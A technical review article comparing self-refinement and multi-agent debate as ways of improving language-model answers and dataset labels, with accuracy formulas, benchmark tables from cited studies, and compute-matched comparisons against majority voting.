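# Self-critique versus multi-agent debate for improving language model outputs and labels

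## How self-refinement and debate work, and what a fair comparison needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often makes mistakes in its first answer. Self-refinement and multi-agent debate are two ways of checking that answer before anyone relies on it. In self-refinement, one model answers, criticises its own answer and revises it, with no outside information. In multi-agent debate, two or more models, which may be copies of the same one, read each other's answers or arguments before the system settles on a final answer. The answer can be a solution to a maths problem, a translation, or a label that puts an item in a dataset into a category. Both methods use several times as much computation as a single answer and sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one.

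Self-refinement also goes by the names self-critique, self-reflection and intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic" to rule out help from people, other models, search engines, calculators or an answer key. A model that runs its own program and reads the error message gets new information, which it would not get from rereading its answer.

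### The self-refinement loop

The best-known version comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. It needs no training. One model plays every role, with a separate prompt (the instruction text, here with a few worked examples) for each:

1. The model writes an initial answer.
2. The same model receives the question and that answer, and writes feedback. The examples in the prompt steer it towards feedback that points at a particular phrase and proposes a concrete change.
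3. The model receives the feedback and writes a revision. Earlier drafts and earlier feedback stay in the prompt.
4. Feedback and revision alternate until a stopping rule ends the loop. The rule can be a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the feedback, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.

In one of their examples, the model writes a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. Its first draft loops through every number. The model then criticizes the loop as slow, suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and uses it in the revision. Some later experiments leave out the feedback step. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, for example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mostly just asked the model the question again.

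Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. The gains were large where quality is a matter of preference. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue responses 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4%. GPT-4's maths score barely rose, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in maths rose above five points, so the revision step could correct answers once an error had been flagged.

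Results with newer models remain mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Self-refinement raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested up to 29 openly available models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

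### Three forms of debate

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two aims of debate. One is oversight, where competing arguments help a judge assess an answer that the judge could not have checked alone. The other is to produce a better answer, and here debate competes with self-refinement. Systems built for this second aim come in three main forms.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for peer exchange in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of a model answer the same question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and is asked to use them "as additional advice" in an updated response. This repeats for a set number of rounds, and the experiments mostly used three copies and two rounds. In the paper's example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds,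 and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems and another counted 595, which is correct. After reading the other solution, the mistaken copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. The copies usually converge on one answer. When they don't, a majority vote over the last round can decide, and Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) later ran the same protocol this way in *Multiagent Finetuning*.

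*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) assigns debaters opposing sides, so they aren't free to agree. One model instance argues the affirmative side. Another is told that it disagrees with the affirmative side's points and must give reasons and its own answer. After each round, a third instance acting as judge decides whether the debate has reached a correct solution and, if so, ends it. If the rounds run out first, the judge picks a final answer from the transcript.

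In a generator-critic setup, the generator proposes an output and the critic only challenges it. In an early case described in the survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), one model made a factual claim and an examiner model probed it for errors over several turns. Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) applied this setup to data tables in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*. Their critic checks each proposed item against the source table and returns a verdict with evidence, for up to three rounds.

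Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most debate systems end in a majority vote, a judge's ruling or a consensus, nearly always with a cap on the number of rounds. The debaters may be copies of one model or different models. With copies of one model, debate adds no knowledge that the model lacked on its own. It differs from self-refinement only in the text in the prompt, which is either another sample's answer or an objection written under a different instruction.

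### The opposing-view explanation

The usual explanation for why that text should matter comes from Liang and colleagues. They argued that a model confident in its answer produces no new ideas when it reflects on that answer, a failure they named degeneration of thought. They listed three possible causes: biases learnt in training, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback. In the common version of the explanation, which relies mainly on the third cause, self-refinement fails because the model sees no opposing view and so confirms its first answer.

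That sentence contains three claims:

- A model that reviews its own answer tends to keep it, even when it is wrong.
- It does so for want of a contrary view.
- Supplying a contrary view makes the final answers more accurate.

Counting how often a model changes its answers under self-review shows whether it tends to keep them, but not why. To test whether missing opposition is the cause, an experimenter must have the same model review the same answer with and without an opposing view. Even if the model changes its answers more often under opposition, it may end up no more accurate, because it can give up right answers as readily as wrong ones.

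Huang and colleagues offered a rival explanation for failed self-correction, arguing that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. Such a model would leave some errors alone and also "correct" right answers. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, recorded both. Across five models, self-correction improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were simply repeated, which fits the view that a model confirms itself. But in 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a nonexistent fault without any opponent prompting it.

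### Counting rescued and damaged answers

A revision changes accuracy in only two ways: it repairs wrong answers and it spoils right ones. Let A be the initial accuracy, r the rescue rate (the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right) and d the damage rate (the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong). Then

new accuracy = A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r.

Yang and colleagues derived this as a weighted sum. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that it holds exactly and requires no assumptions about how models behave. It applies to debate as well as to a model revising alone, as long as the scores before and after cover the same questions and use the same rule.

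Take r = 0.30 and d = 0.05. Out of 1,000 questions, a model that starts at 0.80 has 800 right answers and loses 40 of them, while it repairs 60 of its 200 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 0.82. A model that starts at 0.90 loses 45 and repairs only 30, and falls to 0.885. The quality of the revision is identical in the two cases. The better model simply has more to lose and less to fix. Two of Zhang's results show the same effect with real counts:

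| Case | Initial accuracy | Rescue rate | Damage rate | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.820 |
| Worked example | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 0.174 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 0.430 |
| Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ | 0.893 | 0.350 | 0.054 | 0.882 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed its right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but it still gained over 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with.

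Revision raises accuracy only if r is greater than d multiplied by A/(1 − A). Reitich notes that this multiplier rises from 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 to 19 at 0.95. With r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the break-even accuracy is r/(r + d), or about 0.857. If the two rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy toward this same value from above or below, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows for single questions. A rescue rate of 0.30 is, if anything, generous, since *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured rates between 16.7% and 29.1% in three models, with the lowest for the most accurate model.

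Parmar and colleagues break down the rescue and damage rates for a generator and critic. Rescuing an item requires the critic to recognise the error and the generator to find the right replacement. Damage occurs when the critic wrongly rejects a good item. If the generator always obeys the critic, and a model checks its work only as accurately as it produced it, rescue and damage cancel out at best, and any failed repair causes a net loss. Satisfiability problems are an exception because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. By this reasoning, a second instance needs to check answers more accurately than the first produces them, not just disagree with it.

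The rates also depend on how the request is worded. Yang and colleagues had Llama3-8B revise its answers on three benchmarks. When they repeated the question, the average rescue rate was 29.3% and the damage rate was 9.1%. A prompt that told the model to look for errors raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. According to the formula, this change turns a gain in accuracy into a loss on all three benchmarks. The instruction alone made the model much more likely to abandon its first answer, without any opposing view.

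### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison must first account for the number of model calls. One round of self-refinement takes three calls: answer, feedback and revision. A two-round debate among three instances takes nine, counting the initial answers. Extra calls are useful in themselves because a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Self-consistency uses this variation by sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common, without any criticism or exchange. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote on school maths, and debate scored 85.0% to the vote's 81.0%, but the vote used only three answers. Debate's four-point lead could therefore come from the exchange or from the extra samples. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods nine responses, the vote scored higher.

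Debate can use more tokens (word fragments, the usual unit for measuring model usage) than self-correction even when both make the same number of model calls, because debaters also have to process each other's text. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that one reasoning model working on hard arithmetic word problems used a total of 22,346 tokens per question for debate, 12,461 for self-correction in isolation and 1,811 for a single answer.

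A test of the opposing-view explanation also needs a condition in which the model answers again without peers, because answers can change simply when the question is repeated. An experiment that only compares answers before and after a debate attributes these changes to the debate. Qian describes an experiment by Hao and colleagues (2026) that separates the effect of repetition from the effect of debate by comparing self-reflection with exposure to peers' positions alone and to peers' full reasoning. Qian instead replaces the peer's argument with neutral filler of the same length.

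Huang and colleagues add two rules about the information the model gets at each stage. One is that the initial prompt must describe the task as fully as the feedback prompt does. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and refinement raised the share of those words it used from 44% to 67%. But the initial prompt had not clearly asked for all the words. With that request added, the first draft used 81.8% of them, and refinement lowered the share to 75.1%.

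A fair comparison also must not use an answer key to decide when to stop revising. Some early studies ended the loop as soon as an answer was correct, which forces the damage rate to zero, so accuracy cannot fall. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy started at 75.8% and rose to 89.7% when the key was used this way, but one round of self-correction without the key lowered it from 75.8% to 38.1%.

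### When the thing to correct is a label

Label cleaning means finding wrong labels or values in a dataset and removing or correcting them. For example, a product review that reads "Arrived broken, and they refused a refund" might be labelled "positive". A model that changes the label to "negative" corrects an error. If the same model also changes the label of "Not bad at all" from "positive" to "negative", it introduces a new error. Parmar and colleagues distinguish detecting a wrong entry from repairing it, which also requires supplying the right value. Repair may be impossible when, for instance, a phone number is missing from a customer table.

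In label cleaning, the first answer often comes from a person or another program, so the model checking it may have no answer of its own to confirm. The same arithmetic applies, but A is now the share of labels that are already correct, which is high in a usable dataset. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reviews are labeled correctly. A model with the rates from the worked example would correct 15 of the 50 wrong labels and make about 48 of the right ones wrong, lowering the dataset's accuracy from 95% to just under 92%.

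## The 2023 experiment that introduced the opposing-view explanation

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* first appeared in 2023, and Liang and colleagues published a revised version at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2024. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4. The paper defines degeneration of thought as the state in which a confident model is "unable to generate novel thoughts" through reflection. Liang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so in practice the term covers any wrong answer that the model repeats after reflection.

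The three causes Liang and colleagues suggested would each call for a different remedy. If the model learnt a bias in training, a second copy has the same bias, so adding one shouldn't help much unless its instructions push it towards a different answer. If the model resists changing its answer, it might be enough to present that answer as somebody else's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) later found that a model's bias towards its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Only the remaining cause, limited outside feedback, concerns a missing opposing view. Liang and colleagues expected debate to counter all three causes, so a successful debate could not show which of them was responsible.

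### How the debate runs

In the standard setup, both debaters and the judge run on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both debaters get the same prompt, which contains the question and an instruction to argue "tit for tat", meeting each argument with a counterargument. The affirmative debater speaks first, and both receive the whole debate so far before each turn.

Liang and colleagues call the judge's check after each round its discriminative mode. If the judge finds no correct solution within three rounds, it switches to its extractive mode to choose the final answer. The judge has no answer key, so stopping early doesn't give debate the unfair advantage that Huang and colleagues found in some self-correction studies.

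Stopping early improved the results. When Liang and colleagues made the judge extract a translation after every round, scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, peaked after the first round and never matched those of debates that could stop early. So for most sentences, one answer and one objection were enough, and further argument made the translation worse.

### The rolling-circle problem

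The paper's main example is a geometry puzzle. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of it, without slipping, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does circle A revolve?

A makes four revolutions. If A has radius r, then B has radius 3r, and A's centre travels along a circle of radius r + 3r = 4r. That path is 8πr long, and dividing it by A's circumference, 2πr, gives 4. Dividing B's circumference, 6πr, by A's gives only 3 because it leaves out the extra turn A makes by going around B.

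GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 3. In its reflection, it wrote that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula for the circumference and calculated the revolutions correctly. It said it was confident and repeated 3. The formula and the division were correct, but the model had divided the wrong quantity and did not recheck that choice in its reflection.

In the debate, the affirmative debater also answered 3. The negative debater disagreed, pointed out that A's trip around B adds a turn of its own, and answered 4. The judge sided with the negative debater.

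The system can get the right answer even if the first debater never changes its own in response to an opposing view, because the judge can choose the other debater's. In one of the translation debates, a Chinese sentence used a phrase that literally means "eat up" for destroying an enemy division. The affirmative debater translated it literally, and the negative debater proposed "eliminate". The judge saw no clear winner after the first round. In the second round the affirmative debater still defended "eat up", and the judge chose "eliminate".

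### Results on arithmetic and translation

Liang and colleagues wrote arithmetic questions with appealing wrong answers, like the circle puzzle. The 2023 version of the paper used 50 questions, and the published version used 200. They also tested translation from Chinese on 200 sentences, each containing an ambiguous word whose literal translation is wrong. Three professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them, and human annotators checked whether each translation got the ambiguous word right.

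| Method | Arithmetic, 50 questions | Arithmetic, 200 questions | Translation rating (1–5) | Ambiguous word correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, single answer | 20.0% | 26.0% | 3.14 | 62.5% |
| with chain of thought | 24.0% | 28.0% | – | – |
| with self-reflection | 20.0% | 27.5% | 3.43 | 69.0% |
| with self-consistency | 30.0% | 29.5% | – | – |
| with best of four samples | – | – | 3.16 | 63.5% |
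| with debate | 36.0% | 37.0% | 3.78 | 79.5% |
| GPT-4, single answer | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.41 | 68.5% |

With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. In the best-of-four method, a separate scoring program picks one of four translations.

Debate did better than every other method based on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its translations also received higher human ratings than single answers from GPT-4, although the two tied on COMET at 82.0. In arithmetic it did far worse than GPT-4, which solved both the circle puzzle and the paper's other worked example without debate.

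The arithmetic test had only 200 questions, of which debate solved 74, self-consistency 59 and self-reflection 55. If the runs are treated as independent samples, debate's 7.5-point lead over self-consistency has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. Debate's 9.5-point lead over self-reflection is about twice its standard error.

The questions also favour a method that challenges first answers, because initial accuracy was only 26%. At that accuracy, under the break-even formula, the rescue rate has to exceed only 0.35 times the damage rate. A debate could therefore raise the score even if it spoiled right answers at more than twice the rate at which it repaired wrong ones. The negative debater's role suits these questions because the answer it must oppose is usually wrong. The paper's diagram of the method shows the affirmative debater as a devil and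 the negative debater as an angel who corrects the devil's mistakes.

Results on more ordinary tasks partly address this concern. On AddSub, a set of simple addition and subtraction problems, chain of thought scored 87.3%, self-reflection 87.6% and debate 92.1%. If the debates started from answers as good as those from chain of thought, they must have corrected at least 38% of the errors. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the scores were 70.2%, 70.8% and 73.8%. Debate also scored highest on three tests of symbolic reasoning, 0.8 to 7.2 points above self-reflection. These comparisons leave out self-consistency, the method that came closest to debate on the counterintuitive questions.

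### Telling debaters to disagree more or less

Liang and colleagues varied the instruction on disagreement in the translation task. The extreme versions required the debaters either to reach full consensus on every point or to disagree on every point. Under the default instruction, they didn't need to agree fully, since the aim was to find the correct answer. Another version called for mostly disagreement, with a little consensus on minor points.

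Some disagreement was necessary for good translations, but the strictest instruction, which produced disagreement 98.8% of the time, did not give the best ones. Liang and colleagues suspected that constant opposition turns a debate into a contest to win, though they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that a debater required to oppose everything also opposes correct translations, so its objections don't indicate whether the first translation was wrong.

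In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of instruction on several datasets. They reran the same two-debater protocol with GPT-3.5 and told the opposing debater to agree with the other a given percentage of the time. More agreement improved accuracy on two sets of medical questions, including by about 15% on 376 questions from US medical licensing exams. More disagreement helped on Liang and colleagues' arithmetic questions.

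Smit and colleagues explained the difference by noting that these arithmetic questions are designed to mislead, so a strong opponent is more likely to steer the debate to the right answer. This fits the break-even formula, since challenging answers can do more harm when most of them are already right. But their version of the arithmetic test is weak evidence. It had only 50 questions with two possible answers each, and a single model scored 50%, the same as guessing, so its first answers were no longer mostly wrong.

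*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested finer degrees of disagreement with eight debater prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony before accuracy. Two copies of Qwen3-32B answered commonsense questions in every combination of these roles, without a judge. Accuracy ranged only from 81.98% to 83.87%, and it was lowest when both copies were peacemakers. A single Qwen model scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs. The roles mattered more when Qwen debated a Llama model, with accuracy ranging from 78.95% to 82.06% and peaking with two troublemakers. In many of the other settings, a mixture of the two roles worked best.

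An order to disagree may also change what debaters write without changing their answers. In debates on opinion questions with no correct answer, Qian secretly told one model to oppose whatever message it was answering, and it complied every time. The models it opposed reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of their replies, up from 25.7% in debates without the order. Yet they changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order. A model has less reason to yield on an opinion question than when its arithmetic is wrong, but the result shows why counting disagreements is not a reliable way to measure how often models revise their answers.

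### The judge's choices

Liang and colleagues counted whose translation the judge chose across 200 sentences, using different models in the three roles:

| Affirmative | Negative | Judge | Affirmative chosen | Negative chosen | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 78 | 114 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
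| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

When both debaters used the same model, the judge chose the negative side more often. Liang and colleagues believed this preference accounted for much of debate's gain, since the first translation tends to be wrong on these sentences.

They also concluded that a judge prefers debaters that run on its own model. With GPT-3.5 arguing the affirmative side and GPT-4 the negative, GPT-4's translations won 114 times under a GPT-3.5 judge and 136 times under a GPT-4 judge. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the GPT-3.5 judge also chose GPT-4's translations over those of its own model, by 114 to 78. GPT-4 was the better translator, so a better judge would choose its translations more often even without a bias towards its own model. Distinguishing bias from better judgement would require checking the judge's choices against the human ratings of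 the same translations.

### Which claims the data support

The opposing-view explanation begins with the claim that a model reviewing its own answer tends to keep it, even when the answer is wrong. The arithmetic results fit this claim, since GPT-3.5-Turbo initially got 148 of the 200 questions wrong and self-reflection brought a net gain of only three. Liang and colleagues also measured disagreement directly, as the share of cases in which a reflecting model contradicted its previous answer or the two debaters contradicted each other. Reflection produced little disagreement. But they calculated this share only for questions that chain of thought had answered incorrectly, so it doesn't measure how often either method would abandon a right answer.

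The word "unable" in the definition is too strong. With self-reflection, the model correctly translated 138 of 200 ambiguous words, compared with 125 without it. If its first translations were similar to those made without self-reflection, it corrected at least 13 of the 75 errors. The model could also easily keep its first answer during self-reflection, because the procedure ended as soon as it judged its own work satisfactory, whereas a debate always included at least one challenge to that answer.

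The next claim is that the model keeps its answer because it receives no opposing view. The published version of the paper reports two relevant measures. Bias, the share of translations that human annotators marked as violating common sense, was 29.0% for self-reflection and 24.8% for debate. Diversity, which is higher when two translations share less wording, was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate.

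Much of the diversity gap comes from how the measure works. For self-reflection, it compares a model's first translation with the same model's revision. For debate, it compares the affirmative debater's translation with that of the negative debater, which is told to disagree. A high score shows that the negative debater followed its instructions, but not that the affirmative debater produced new ideas after reading the objection. The disagreement measure has the same flaw. A fairer comparison would track the affirmative debater's own answers before and after the objection, or tell a lone model to argue against its first answer.

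The bias figures don't have this problem, since they measure errors in the translations, but they don't show what caused the improvement either. Debate and self-reflection used different instructions and stopping rules and generated different amounts of text, and only debate had a judge to choose between answers. Any of these differences could have reduced the errors, so the data leave the second claim untested.

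The methods used different amounts of computation. A one-round debate takes three model calls and a three-round debate at least nine. On the arithmetic questions, self-reflection generated 1.83 times as much text as chain of thought, and debate 2.46 times as much, or about a third more than self-reflection. These figures leave out the growing transcript that each debater had to read. Best-of-four raised accuracy on ambiguous words by just one point, which suggests that extra attempts alone would not have solved the translation problem. But that method relied on an automatic scorer to choose the best attempt, and the scorer may have scored a good translation too low.

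Liang and colleagues found higher accuracy with debate on every task they reported. This supports the claim that a contrary view makes final answers more accurate, but only for their whole procedure, on their tasks and with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Later tests that accounted for computation were less favourable, and *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* found that debate did not use extra computation effectively. The rerun by Smit and colleagues casts more direct doubt on the claim, because the original protocol's final answers were less accurate, averaged over their datasets, than the first debater's opening answers. They attributed the loss to the second debater, which had to contradict the first even when the first was right.

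## Debate compared with repeated sampling at equal compute

Liang and colleagues did not establish whether debate performed better because of its arguments or because it produced more answers to choose from. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote over the same number of answers. They also measured how accuracy changes when a model corrects itself alone, which is relevant to the claim that a model working alone only confirms its first answer.

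### Accuracy before and after self-correction

Each model went through up to two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice commonsense questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one source). GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 from CommonsenseQA. The other models answered 200 from each, and the HotpotQA set had 100 questions.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
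|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
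| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model ended below its starting score on every benchmark, so every model must have changed some of its first answers. GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonsenseQA over two rounds, which means it changed at least 45% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers. By the same reasoning, Llama-2 changed at least 41% of its right answers to wrong ones on GSM8K and 43% on CommonsenseQA.

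GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K look more like self-confirmation. It kept 74.7% of its answers, though it changed about 16 more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The two GPT-4 models kept their first answers more often than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 did, which Huang and colleagues thought might reflect greater confidence or greater resistance to a leading prompt.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" traces the collapse on CommonsenseQA to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question. Asking the model to find problems with its answer can then push it towards another option. Three different wordings of the request all lowered accuracy for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2.

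### Debate against a vote

Huang and colleagues reran Du and colleagues' debate protocol with the original prompt, three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. They used the whole GSM8K test set, whereas Du and colleagues had used 100 questions. With a single answer per question, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7%.

| Responses per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
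| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The debate began with three independent answers, and a vote over three such answers scored 82.5%. Two rounds of discussion added about half a point, while adding six more independent answers to the vote added 5.7. With nine responses each, voting scored 5.2 points higher than debate, a difference of nearly four standard errors if the two runs are independent samples. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as another way to find the most consistent answer, in which the models do the voting themselves.

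Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects more directly by taking a vote among the debaters before they had read each other's answers. This vote uses the debate's own first answers, so it always costs less than the debate. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
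| Vote before debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate reversed part of the gain from voting, and with Qwen it eventually reversed all of it. The worst case was simple arithmetic, where the vote among the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time before the debate and 76% after two rounds. Debate did better on some other tasks, such as commonsense questions, where it raised Qwen's score from 83.0% to 85.7%. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 75.7% on GSM8K with a single answer, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with a two-round debate.

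### Why discussion can weaken a vote

Choi and colleagues explained these results with a simple mathematical model. Each copy keeps a count of support for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its count. When it reads other copies' answers, it adds them to its counts. Suppose a copy's counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, each also right with probability 0.6. On average, three of them are right, so the counts become 6 and 4 and the probability is still 0.6.

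A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. One debate can drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the average across debates stays the same. Because the derivation assumes that a copy counts the answers it reads and gives no extra weight to a better argument, it shows only what would happen if arguments were useless. The evidence that real debates behave this way is that the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

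Debate can make the final vote worse even when each model copy's accuracy stays the same, because copies that have read each other's answers are more likely to make the same mistake. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) measured this effect with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. After debate, the copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

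Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this convergence. They treated each answer as the product of a hidden concept, or way of understanding the question. A model that reads other answers weighs each concept by how well it fits the question and by how probable it makes every answer the model has read. These probabilities multiply, so a large group of similar answers can outweigh how well a concept fits the question. For example, suppose a model initially assigns the correct concept four times the probability of a common misconception. If it reads three wrong answers, each twice as likely under the misconception, the odds change from 4:1 in favour of the correct concept to 2:1 against it.

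Copies of one model, or models with similar training data, tend to share misconceptions, so most of their first answers can contain the same error. Estornell and Liu concluded that debate among similar models tends towards the majority view, even when a shared misconception produced that majority. A vote over the first answers selects the majority view with less compute.

Choi and colleagues also tested ways to keep debate from losing correct answers. When they used an answer key to lock in each correct answer as soon as a copy produced it, Qwen's average after five rounds reached 82.9%, well above the vote. Debate was therefore correcting many wrong answers but also losing correct ones. Without the key, they required each copy to keep any answer that matched the majority, which brought a two-round debate to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote's 76.9%.

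### Dividing a fixed budget between samples and rounds

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, gave self-refinement, debate and self-consistency the same limit of 16 responses per problem. Self-refinement used them for 16 rounds by a single model, and self-consistency for 16 independent answers. Debate used them in three ways, from two debaters over eight rounds to eight debaters over two. These are the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems:

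| Model | Self-refinement | 2 debaters, 8 rounds | 4 debaters, 4 rounds | 8 debaters, 2 rounds | Vote over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.4% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5% | 76.0% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.8% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 77.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
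| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 77.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |

From left to right, the methods spend more of the budget on independent answers and less on revision. Accuracy rises at every step except the last one for GPT-4o-mini. Debate beats self-refinement throughout, as the opposing-view explanation predicts, but voting also beats self-refinement, and it involves no opposing views. The model working alone rarely changed its answers, so a lack of new answers could explain its low scores as well as a lack of opposition could.

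Debate did relatively better on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, when the models were small. Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.1% with four debaters and 8.9% with the vote. The test had 60 problems, from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, so debate led by little more than one problem. GPT-4o scored 13.3% with debate and 16.7% with the vote, which put the vote ahead by two problems.

Yang, Yi and colleagues suggested that answers to very hard problems are too scattered for a vote to find the right one, but that a debater may recognise it when reading it. They found that when exactly one of four copies of the 3B model began with the right answer, the debate still ended correctly 64% of the time. A vote over those four first answers could at best produce a tie. This is good evidence that debate can spread a right answer held by a minority, although on MATH500 the benefit was too small for debate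 to outperform more sampling.

### Assigned opposition against simpler methods

The opposing-view explanation should apply most strongly when a debater is told to disagree. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested Liang and colleagues' protocol alongside Du and colleagues' peer exchange and three later designs. They compared each design with a single chain-of-thought answer in all 36 pairings of four models with nine benchmarks. Each debate generally used about six model calls.

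Peer exchange was significantly better than chain of thought in 13.9% of the combinations and significantly worse in 41.7%. Liang and colleagues' protocol was never better and was worse in 77.8%. On commonsense questions with GPT-4o-mini, their protocol scored 68.1%, compared with 82.9% for chain of thought and 83.8% for self-consistency. Compared with direct answers, their protocol corrected many errors but also changed many right answers to wrong ones. Peer exchange made fewer changes of both kinds.

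The comparison is a little unfair to peer exchange because its prompts did not explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning. Peer exchange improved when Zhang and colleagues added that instruction. A missing instruction can't explain the weaker results of Liang and colleagues' protocol, which already included such reasoning. Debate sometimes did better than self-consistency. For example, on a set of competition maths problems with GPT-4o-mini, peer exchange scored 75.4% and self-consistency scored 74.0%.

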